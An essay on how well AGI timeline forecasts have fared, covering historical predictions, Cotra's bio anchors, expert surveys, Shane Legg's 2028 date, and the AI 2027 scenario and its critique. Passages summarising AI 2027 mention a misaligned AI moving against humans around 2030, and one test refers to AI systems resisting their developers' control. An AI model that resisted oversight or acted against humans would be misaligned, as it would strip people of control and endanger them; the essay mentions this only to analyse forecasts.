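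I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, published several forecasts of when it would happen. In 1962 he guessed 1978, 16 years away. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, 24 years away. Eight years had passed without such a machine, and his expected wait had grown by eight years, as it should under Laplace's rule for someone who does not know the hazard rate. The revision was reasonable, but both forecasts were too early.

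Not everyone in the field agreed with these men. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected AI at the level of an adult human within 20 years, and another 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years. Both groups' predictions were too early. The remaining 42% correctly predicted that it would take more than 50 years (percentages are rounded).

According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that did one specialized job for a business. One of them configured orders for a computer manufacturer and saved it an estimated $40 million a year. The industry later disappointed many investors, but it had not promised them human-level AI, so the boom does not count as a second failed prediction of AGI.

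### A study of 95 predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to judge AI arrival predictions as a group. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 from the literature. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single date. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the stated year if a forecaster gave one with a 50% chance, and the median answer for a group of experts. Some people had predicted only a somewhat weaker or stronger kind of AI, and he used their dates unchanged. He also had to decide whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

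The predicted dates for AI's arrival were often 50 years apart, so many of them had to be badly wrong. But the predicted waits formed a cluster. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they had put AI a similar number of years away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures.

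They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The finding about experts rested on a mistake. Grace noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column for how each forecaster had reached the prediction, in which 62 entries relied on "expert authority". Grace explains in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the same person could argue from authority in one prediction and from a model in another, so Good, Kurzweil and three others appeared among both the "experts" and the "non-experts". In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake and noted that Grace could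 find it only because the data were public.

Armstrong then counted again, using groups based on what people actually did:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predictions now look different. People working on general AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years, and people outside all these fields were the most doubtful. The groups are small, and a gap between experts and others does not show that the experts are right, but it removes the main evidence that expertise made no difference.

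The recount still found a cluster of predictions about 20 years ahead. This is the study's most repeated finding, usually as a joke that AI is always 20 years away, but it is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. A prediction made after 1950 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date before then, so the failed predictions necessarily had fairly short waits. An honest forecaster would also keep giving the same wait if they thought AI had the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hadn't already arrived. If the median wait had truly been 20 years ever since 1956, there would still have been a one in eight chance of no human-level AI by 2016. Its absence is therefore some evidence, though not very strong, that the typical forecast was too early.

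AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data with 65 entries, which excludes duplicates and whole surveys entered as single predictions. Predictions from before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, but most were made within 20 years of one another, so they provide little evidence about whether people had learned from earlier failures. However, all six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than the median of 30 years away, which would happen by chance only one time in 64.

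### Missed dates since 2016

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) keeps score of prominent recent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 entries and marked four of them as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years.
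- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by 2025.

The one success was a prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

Only Musk's prediction was about anything like AGI. Hinton's was just about radiology, and he could have been wrong about that while being right about the general pace of AI. Whether Altman was wrong depends on how much work an agent must do before it has "joined" a workforce.

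The length of the delay also matters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. He estimated that a listener would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. A delay of that length is serious for somebody planning next year's budget but would hardly affect a warning about the next 20 years.

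### Dates that now look too late

Nobody can yet prove that a forecast of AGI in 2050 was too late, because AGI could still take that long. But since 2020, some forecasters have abandoned late dates, events have contradicted some of the assumptions behind those dates, and some intermediate milestones have arrived decades earlier than forecast.

The Metaculus estimate that moved from 2049 to 2033 comes from a question by Barnett (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised*. According to a copy of the question on Manifold, the AI must meet several criteria, including passing a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. After 2023 the estimate moved in both directions. In February 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a median of April 2030, with the middle half of the probability between late 2026 and early 2038. By October 2025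 the median was October 2033, and in late 2026 it was back at April 2030. The move toward later dates during 2025 was much smaller than the move toward earlier dates over five years.

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020, also for Open Philanthropy, is the clearest case of a late date, because she published the assumptions that led to it. She used the human brain and other biological comparisons to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. She then estimated how fast "effective compute" would grow, counting both additional computing power and better algorithms, which get more out of the same hardware. The calculation was roughly:

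years to wait = log(effective compute needed ÷ effective compute available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Cotra's median came out around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains why that now seems about 20 years too late. She expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. If AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, reaching that level takes about 22 years at the first rate and about 12 at the second.

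Most of the error in Cotra's model came from her estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. She had assumed that they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the true figure was closer to 200%. Her main source was a study of older image-recognition programs, which had improved more slowly than the most advanced AI later did. She had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

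The range in Cotra's 2020 report was also too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. If AI of this kind arrives by about 2030, a forecaster who gave that a 50% chance in 2020 will deserve at least five times as much added credit as Cotra. The same likelihood-ratio test counts against forecasters who confidently predict dates that are too early. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. Yudkowsky, whose own dates have a mixed record, had argued in response to her report that AI would probably come sooner.

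Mathematics has produced the largest error of this kind so far. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. But in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the advance in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Sarma and colleagues report that experts on the LEAP panel disagreed widely in 2025, when a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that this would happen by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30%. Todd had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%.

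The wrong forecast about mathematics shows that experts' predictions can be decades too late, even on a question they are well placed to understand. The same researchers may not be equally wrong about AGI, because computers can check proofs, which gives AI unusually clear feedback that much other work lacks.

### How well people predicted 2025 and 2026

Short-term forecasts are easier to grade. Epoch AI scored 421 people's survey responses about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most found the survey through an AI newsletter and its social media posts, and many were early in their careers. Half expected that by 2030 AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

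| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple office tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
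| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The group predicted progress almost exactly on two benchmarks, but underestimated it on two others and underestimated revenue by about half. OpenAI raised its own rating from "medium" to "high" for the danger that its AI could help people make chemical, biological or similar weapons, though the group had given this only a 30% chance.

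LEAP panelists predicted FrontierMath scores less accurately. In August 2025, Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted that the best score at the end of 2026 would be 32%. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters on the panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not have a large effect on total economic output or employment by now.

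Accurate short-term forecasts do not show when AGI will come. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as those who expected them later. One reason is that people can agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Erdil, for example, expects a long wait largely because he thinks high scores are weak evidence of whether AI can replace workers. Accuracy about 2025 can show that someone understands how fast test scores improve, but not how much of human work those tests represent.

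### What lists of failures leave out

A list of failed predictions tends to consist mostly of predictions that AI would arrive soon. A 1970 forecast that AI would take 200 years cannot appear on one until 2170. Sceptics also tend to say that something is far away without naming a year, which makes their errors harder to record. Marcus's dismissal of Schmidt's forecast was unusual because it was specific enough to be proven wrong.

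Lists of predictions also favor people with exciting things to say. AI Impacts found that people who made public predictions gave dates about a decade earlier than similar people who were surveyed. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) points out that becoming an AI researcher probably takes some optimism about the field. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one widely used collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and people whom one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. Dozens of similar failures may therefore reflect a few shared opinions.

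Most old predictions don't include probabilities. One person may name the first year by which they think AI is more likely than not, while another names the year by which they think it is almost certain. If both years pass without AI arriving, the second person has made a far worse error, but the two errors look the same on most lists of predictions.

The table shows which of the forecasts above came from people who were also warning of a danger, the distinction that matters most for warnings about AI.

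| Forecaster | Expected date | Outcome | Warning of AI catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1967 (chess), 1980 (any work) | Too early | No |
| Minsky | Within a generation of 1967 | Too early | No |
| Good | 1978, later about 1994 | Too early | Only in passing |
| Hinton | 2021 (radiology) | Too early | Not until 2023 |
| Musk | End of 2025 | Too early | Yes |
| Altman | 2025 (agents at work) | Too early, or partly right | Yes |
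| Amodei | 2025 (90% of code) | Too early | Yes |
| Cotra | About 2050 | Probably too late | Yes |
| Metaculus forecasters, 2021 | 2049 | Probably too late | Not part of the question |
| Epoch AI's 421 respondents | End of 2025 (benchmarks) | Close | Three-quarters put the risk above 10% |

The failed predictions of the 1950s and 1960s came mostly from enthusiasts. I. J. Good came closest to a warning when he wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough for them to control. But he also thought that human survival depended on building one early. These cases are good evidence that AI is hard to predict, and anyone who gives a date today should allow for that. They cannot show that people who fear AI are worse at predicting dates than people who welcome it.

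Musk, Altman and Amodei have all warned about AI, but they also run companies that build it. This gave them commercial reasons to promise rapid progress, so it is hard to attribute their early dates to fear. Cotra had no AI product to sell, and her predicted date was too late. These ten hand-picked entries show that people who warn of danger do not always expect AI too soon, but they are far too few to give an error rate for such people.

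### How far apart forecasts are now

In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). A few months earlier, the median expert on the LEAP panel had predicted AGI in 2050. The dates differ partly because Legg and the panel were predicting different things.

Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports from an earlier interview that he expects it to be followed three to six years later by "full AGI", which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories.

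Under LEAP's definition, an AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also be on sale, and running it must cost at most five times as much as employing a person to do the same work. An AI could match a typical person at most mental tasks and still not meet this definition if, for example, it was much worse than a very good tax lawyer at the lawyer's job.

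The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considered 80% likely. On the same assumption, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A single forecaster with those views would give AGI a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their overall median would be in the late 2050s.

Definitions can move a date by that much or more. Sarma and colleagues note that in 2023 AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labor until 2116. But differing definitions do not explain all of the gap between Legg and the panel. If minimal AGI came at the end of 2027, Legg's full AGI would follow between about 2030 and 2033. Legg's full AGI is in some respects a higher standard than LEAP's AGI, and even LEAP's is unlikely by then on the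 panel's figures.

The panel's answers may already be out of date. The survey closed on May 11, 2026, about four months before OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution, and the panel's near-term forecasts already looked too conservative. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On May 8, METR reported a model that had already reached 3.1 hours.

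Legg's forecast will be the first to be tested. Suppose a listener puts equal trust in Legg's 65% chance that minimal AGI arrives before 2028 and a sceptic's 5%. If it arrives by then, the listener's trust in Legg's figure should rise from 50% to about 93%, and if it doesn't, that trust should fall to about 27%. This assumes people can agree on whether minimal AGI has arrived. Some already thought in early 2026 that AGI existed, and others may think the AI of 2027 still falls short on some task that most people do easily.

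## Telling honest revision from evasion after a missed date

If 2028 begins and most people agree that minimal AGI has not arrived, Legg could point out that he had given that outcome a 35% chance, and then publish a later estimate with his reasons. This would be an honest revision, because he would be changing his estimate in response to the evidence and leaving the miss on the record. If he instead said that "minimal AGI" had always meant something that already exists, he would be evading the miss by rewording his claim so that it no longer counts.

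A forecaster can evade without being dishonest, because most forecasts are vague and people easily remember their own as better than they were. Evasion is also hard to spot from the new date alone, because a forecaster who revises and one who evades may both name 2031.

### The group that waited for a flood

Many people expect evasion after a missed date because of a famous case from 1954. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, told her followers that a great flood would come on December 21 and that flying saucers would rescue them the day before. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group under cover and described it in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). They wrote that when no saucer came, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had turned away most reporters now telephoned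 the newspapers themselves. The psychologists concluded that committed believers who support each other will keep a disproved belief and recruit harder than before. The case helped launch Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with the facts or with each other.

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) argues from Festinger's newly unsealed papers that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's chief followers, wrote to more than 50 editors and publishers in August 1954. The book says that apparently none printed his announcement, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a UFO magazine. The psychologists' notes describe members "working, pounding, and forcing" to convert five teenage visitors before the flood was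 due.

The psychologists also influenced what they were studying. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the prediction failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. She wrote the message about the canceled flood only after he came back and announced that his doubts were gone. The group broke up soon afterward. Martin's later followers filled 24 books with her teachings and did not defend the prediction in any of them.

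In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* (2025), the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that the focus on recruiting is narrow, and notes that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure. Kelly answers that the psychologists had set out to explain belief in a particular failed prophecy, not a general belief in UFOs.

However, the aftermath includes a clear case of evasion. In 1955 Martin told a magazine editor that she hadn't really expected saucers to pick anyone up physically, and Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly treats these remarks as evidence that they had given up the belief. They had also reworded it in a way that an empty backyard could not disprove. People may reword a claim to save face after they have stopped believing it.

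If Kelly is right, we should not assume that people usually become more certain after a missed date. He lists four later studies of religious groups, including a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses. In these studies, failed predictions did not produce the surge in recruiting that Festinger's theory predicts, and in several cases they weakened the group. He adds that scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive, because groups that collapse leave less to study.

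People worried about AI had relied on the story too. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Kelly's paper undercuts Yudkowsky's well-known essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs". In it, Yudkowsky argues that doubters leave first after a failure, so the remaining group is more extreme. A group's average confidence can rise this way without anyone becoming more certain. If five members are 90% confident and five are 40% confident, the average is 65%. If four of the doubters leave, it rises to about 82%. A fair test for evasion should therefore track individuals over time rather than the average opinion of the remaining members.

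### "Off on timing"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions about world politics and economics from political experts, a much larger body of evidence than one small group provides. The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* reports that the forecasters were often only slightly more accurate than chance.

Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* also describes how experts responded to failed forecasts. He asked them how confident they were in their own view of a situation, and how likely an event would be if that view was right or if a rival view was right. From their answers, he could calculate how much the outcome should change their confidence. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her view, and thinks a coup is 70% likely if she is right and 30% likely if the rival view is right. If no coup happens, her confidence should fall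 to about 63%. Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed usually lowered their confidence less than their own answers implied.

They justified this with what Tetlock called belief system defenses. CXO Advisory's summary of the book lists three of them. Experts said that only their timing was wrong, that the predicted event had nearly happened, or that they had been unlucky. Any of these can be true, but Tetlock was suspicious because experts applied them unevenly. Those whose forecasts had come true rarely said that they had nearly been wrong or that they had been lucky with the timing.

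In 1968, Simon could have said that his prediction about computer chess was wrong only on timing, and he would have been right, although a computer champion was still 29 years away. He could have said the same about machines doing any work a person can do, and that wait has been much longer. Nobody in 1968 could have used the excuse alone to tell which of the two was closer.

The defense that only the timing was wrong is strongest when the forecaster had already given later dates a substantial share of the probability, and when the process that should produce the event is visibly under way. Anyone who uses it is still admitting that things moved more slowly than they expected. Some theories are also about speed itself. For example, if AI takes over AI research and no intelligence explosion follows, someone who predicted one cannot blame the timing alone.

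### A proposal to reconsider in 2028

Some people in the AI risk community worried about evasion before the predicted dates arrived. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that LessWrong's readers "pause and seriously reconsider the focus on doom" if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as in 2025. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's instruction to a broker to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. The order lets the investor decide while calm rather than in a panic.

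Valentine expected people to say in 2028 that timelines had turned out a little longer, but that AGI was now really just around the corner. A friend had likened this to a Shepard tone, an illusion in which overlapping notes fade in and out in a loop so that the sound seems to rise forever. Valentine accepted that AI had advanced and that the danger was plausible, but saw a loop in how people talked about the threat. One possible cause, Valentine suggested, is that some people project old, unexamined pain onto the world and need the danger to sound ever more dire.

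Valentine admitted that this theory would be hard to disprove, and also foresaw that if the events of *AI 2027* failed to happen, its supporters could make the awkward excuse that the scenario had prevented those events by going viral. Martin's message about the flood was the same kind of excuse. Warnings do sometimes prevent disasters, so the excuse is not absurd, but anyone who uses it should be able to name the decision that changed and show that the change slowed AI down.

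Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that 2028 was the wrong year to stop and reconsider, because "most people do not expect anything particularly terrible to have happened by 2028". Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. He estimated that reconsidering in 2028 would make no sense under about 80% of the predictions people had registered.

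He was right that a quiet 2028 would prove little against forecasters who had thought it likely. But if every deadline is too early to count, the community never has to reconsider, which was Valentine's complaint. Each forecaster could solve this by naming the year by which they are 90% sure the AI will have arrived, and agreeing to treat a miss at that point as serious.

Habryka suggested a checkpoint based on a cause of progress rather than a year, so it would still be useful if his dates were wrong. He expected the situation to become steadily tenser until developers could no longer make AI larger just by spending more on existing hardware. After that, they would need the world to produce many more chips, and progress might slow markedly.

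Valentine's condition may be impossible to judge. AI in 2026 can already do mathematics that most researchers in 2025 thought was decades away, so in that sense 2028 will hardly feel the same. But the mood on LessWrong could be just as anxious, and Valentine was writing mainly about the mood.

### Five tests

The same few questions can be put to anyone who has missed a date.

1. Did the forecaster publish probabilities beforehand? Someone who named only a year can later say that it was the most likely year, the median or just an illustration. Published probabilities prevent this, and they also protect a forecaster whose 30% event did not happen.
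2. Have the revisions gone both ways? A forecaster who is following the evidence should sometimes move closer and sometimes further away, as the Metaculus estimate has. This is the weakest of the tests, because an honest date can recede every year until the event happens.
3. Did the milestone stay the same? A new estimate for the old milestone can be compared with the old estimate. A new estimate for a new milestone can't.
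4. Does the explanation rest on evidence that could have pointed the other way? "AI's score on this test rose half as fast as I expected" passes, because the score could have risen twice as fast. "The future is always messier than it looks" fails, because it would fit any miss.
5. Would any outcome have lowered the estimate of the danger? Someone who says that fast progress is dangerous because there is no time to prepare, and that slow progress is dangerous because cheap hardware will pile up, may be right on both points. But both cannot push the estimate up.

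The last test relies on the rule that a forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of her possible future estimates. If an early arrival would raise her estimate of the danger, a late one has to lower it.

She may reply that the date has no bearing on the danger. That is consistent, and it means a missed date shouldn't change her estimate. She still needs to name something that would lower it, such as years of trials in which AI systems never resist their developers' control. If nothing would, her estimate didn't depend on evidence even before the date was missed.

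These tests measure how much an outsider can learn from a forecaster's record, not whether the forecaster is right. Todd's record includes an example of passing. In March 2025 he argued that four sources of progress would last through 2028, including larger training runs and letting models think for longer before they answer. He also gave figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. In October 2026 he compared those figures with the results and wrote that they had been too slow. This was easier to admit than the opposite mistake, because critics had accused him of believing the industry's hype and the error helped his side of that argument. He will face a harder test when he has to score a forecast that was too fast.

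### Legg's forecast for 2028

Legg is a good subject for the tests because he has given a similar date for so long. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), he wrote that he had predicted "roughly human level AGI" in 2025 for the previous ten years. By then he had worked out a full probability distribution, which peaked around 2025 and had a mean of 2028. A mailing-list copy of the post is dated December 7, 2009, so it was not written later and backdated. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023) traces the forecast only to 2011, two years after Legg published the 2028 figure.

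| Year | What Legg was predicting | His figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Peak 2025, average 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 |
| 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| 2023 | AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |

Legg easily passes the test of publishing probabilities, but his 2009 range was probably too narrow. The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments that someone so confident should be able to explain why other well-informed people disagreed, and named a cognitive scientist who did. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. Two years later Legg kept the same headline date but was much less certain of it. He gave a 10% chance that the AI would take until after 2050, whereas his 2009 range had left only about 5% for the years after 2036.

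Legg had to update to keep the same date for 17 years, though doing so may look like a refusal to update. He said in 2011 that his forecast had a lognormal shape, a curve with a long tail of late dates. With the peak and average he gave in 2009, such a curve has a median of about 2027. By the end of 2025, the dates holding about 40% of its probability would have passed without AGI, and the median of the remaining probability would be near the end of 2030. Legg still said 2028, so he must have thought that progress in AI had brought the date forward by two or three years.

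The increase to 65% required even stronger evidence. Suppose that at the end of 2025 Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving within two years, with the same chance each year if it had not already arrived. If 2026 then passed without it, his estimate for 2027 would have been about 29%. To reach 65%, he must have thought the news from 2026 was about four and a half times as likely if minimal AGI was coming in 2027 as it was otherwise. There was a lot of such news in 2026, but it is reasonable to ask which parts of it he had in mind.

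The reasons he gave in 2009 could have supported the opposite conclusion. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020, and machine learning to produce a working substitute for the brain's cortex within about ten years. The first supercomputer to pass that speed on the standard test did so in 2022, two years late. In 2011 he predicted that an impressive "proto-AGI", with basic learned vision, hearing, movement and language, would exist within eight years. DeepMind's Gato, which combined most of those abilities in a single system, appeared in 2022. Both predictions were slightly too early.

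Legg's record is least clear on the milestone he was predicting. In 2009, "roughly human level" could have meant the ability of a typical person, which is close to what he now calls minimal AGI. It could also have included what the best people can do, which he now calls full AGI. According to The Decoder, he told an interviewer that full AGI would come three to six years after minimal AGI. His 2028 forecast has therefore held since 2009 if he meant typical human ability. If he meant to include what the best people can do, it has slipped to the early 2030s, although he still predicts minimal AGI for 2028.

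Legg said in 2011 that the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and that nobody had a good estimate. There is plenty of room for evidence to change so wide a range, but he did not say what evidence would. He never claimed to know how large the danger was, so whether his date proves right or wrong will be weak evidence about it.

### When the meaning of AGI changes

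Legg also predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived even after it did. He may be right, but this prediction makes his forecast harder to prove wrong. If people say in 2028 that AGI has not arrived, his forecast may have failed, or they may be the sceptics he predicted. Only a judge using a definition of AGI fixed in advance could settle which.

There is no such common definition. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, now expects AGI within two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He proposes an "Einstein Test", in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Few people could do that, so an AI could match most people at most mental tasks and still fail. Legg's and Hassabis's dates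 are at most a couple of years apart, but Hassabis is predicting something considerably harder.

Definitions also differ on cost. Open Philanthropy's 2021 definition required AI to cost no more than a person doing the same work, while the LEAP panel's allows it to cost up to five times as much. An AI that did everything an accountant does at three times an accountant's salary would meet the LEAP panel's cost limit but not Open Philanthropy's.

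The definition of AGI can determine whether a forecaster looks accurate. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave AGI a 70% chance by 2030 scores 0.09 if people decide it arrived and 0.49 if they decide it didn't. If she could choose the definition in 2031, she could improve her score more than fivefold without having known anything more about AI.

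Sceptics can also revise their claims, by adding a requirement each time AI meets the last one. Sometimes they have a good reason. Many people once thought a machine would need something like general intelligence to play chess at champion level. The machine that beat the champion could do almost nothing else, so it was reasonable to conclude that chess had been a poor test of general intelligence. Denying that the machine had won would have been evasive, and so would betting against it and then claiming that real chess had always required understanding the game.

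## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

Few forecasters have published as much checkable work as the AI Futures Project, the small research group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. Since April 2025 it has published a month-by-month scenario, the model behind its dates, a grade for its own early predictions, and several revisions of those dates, some later and some earlier.

### A story set in 2027, with later medians

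*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its AI agents improve gradually until early 2027, when they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research considerably. Superintelligence follows by about the end of that year. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, a misaligned AI could then move against humans "as early as 2030", once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

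In that summary, the team also told readers to treat the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that it saw about a one in five chance of AI advancing that fast or faster.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives dates for the scenario's first big step, the "superhuman coder". This is AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and the company must be able to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget. Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster, gave a median of 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to some time after 2050. Nikola Jurkovic's median was 2028, and three professional forecasters from FutureSearch together gave 2033. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028.

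### titotal's criticism of the model

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long criticism of the timeline model. The model relied on METR's measure of AI's "time horizon", which is the length of task, timed by how long a skilled person takes, that AI can complete at a given success rate. In early 2025 the best AI had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this was doubling every 4.5 months. They gave a 40 to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In that case, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is:

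4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. When another critic changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most common arrival year for a superhuman coder was still 2026, and the median was 2035. titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit METR's few data points, and their predictions for superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never. titotal found that a graph the team had circulated as its prediction did not come from the model.

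Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and defended the model as the "least bad" available, since any such forecast has to use judgment where data are lacking. Lifland had already revised the model, which moved its two methods' medians from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. He apologized for having put the revision on the website without announcing it. Months later, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a programming error that had made one method's median about nine months too early.

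The forecast had not yet missed any dates. titotal's criticism was a good reason to trust the model less and to spread probability over a wider range of dates. It had no bearing on whether superhuman AI would be dangerous, because it examined only the timeline model. But someone who had taken the whole scenario seriously because of its impressive appendices had reason to reconsider the frightening parts too.

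### Doomsday postponed

In late November 2025, after Kokotajlo had spoken publicly about his longer timelines, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that readers could "rest more easily" and that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. The second claim was much stronger than the revision supported, because a forecaster who thinks AGI will probably not come this decade can still see a substantial chance of it by 2029.

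Marcus also repeated his earlier judgment that events had only a "very small probability" of going exactly as the scenario described. He was right, but the same is true of any month-by-month story, including one in which everything goes well.

A month later, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the model that titotal had criticized. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. An important reason was that the team now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. The milestone had also changed to an "Automated Coder", which is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

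The three-to-five-year difference was between two models, and the forecasters' own dates had moved less. Lifland's median moved from 2030 for a superhuman coder to early 2032 for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median was now late 2029.

The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", but the date he had moved was for AI that can code autonomously. Longterm Wiki names the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent as outlets that compared the mode of the old forecast with the median of the new one. An admirer was also confused, telling the AI Futures Project that going from 2027 to 2031 was "such a drastic slowdown" that the team lost some trust.

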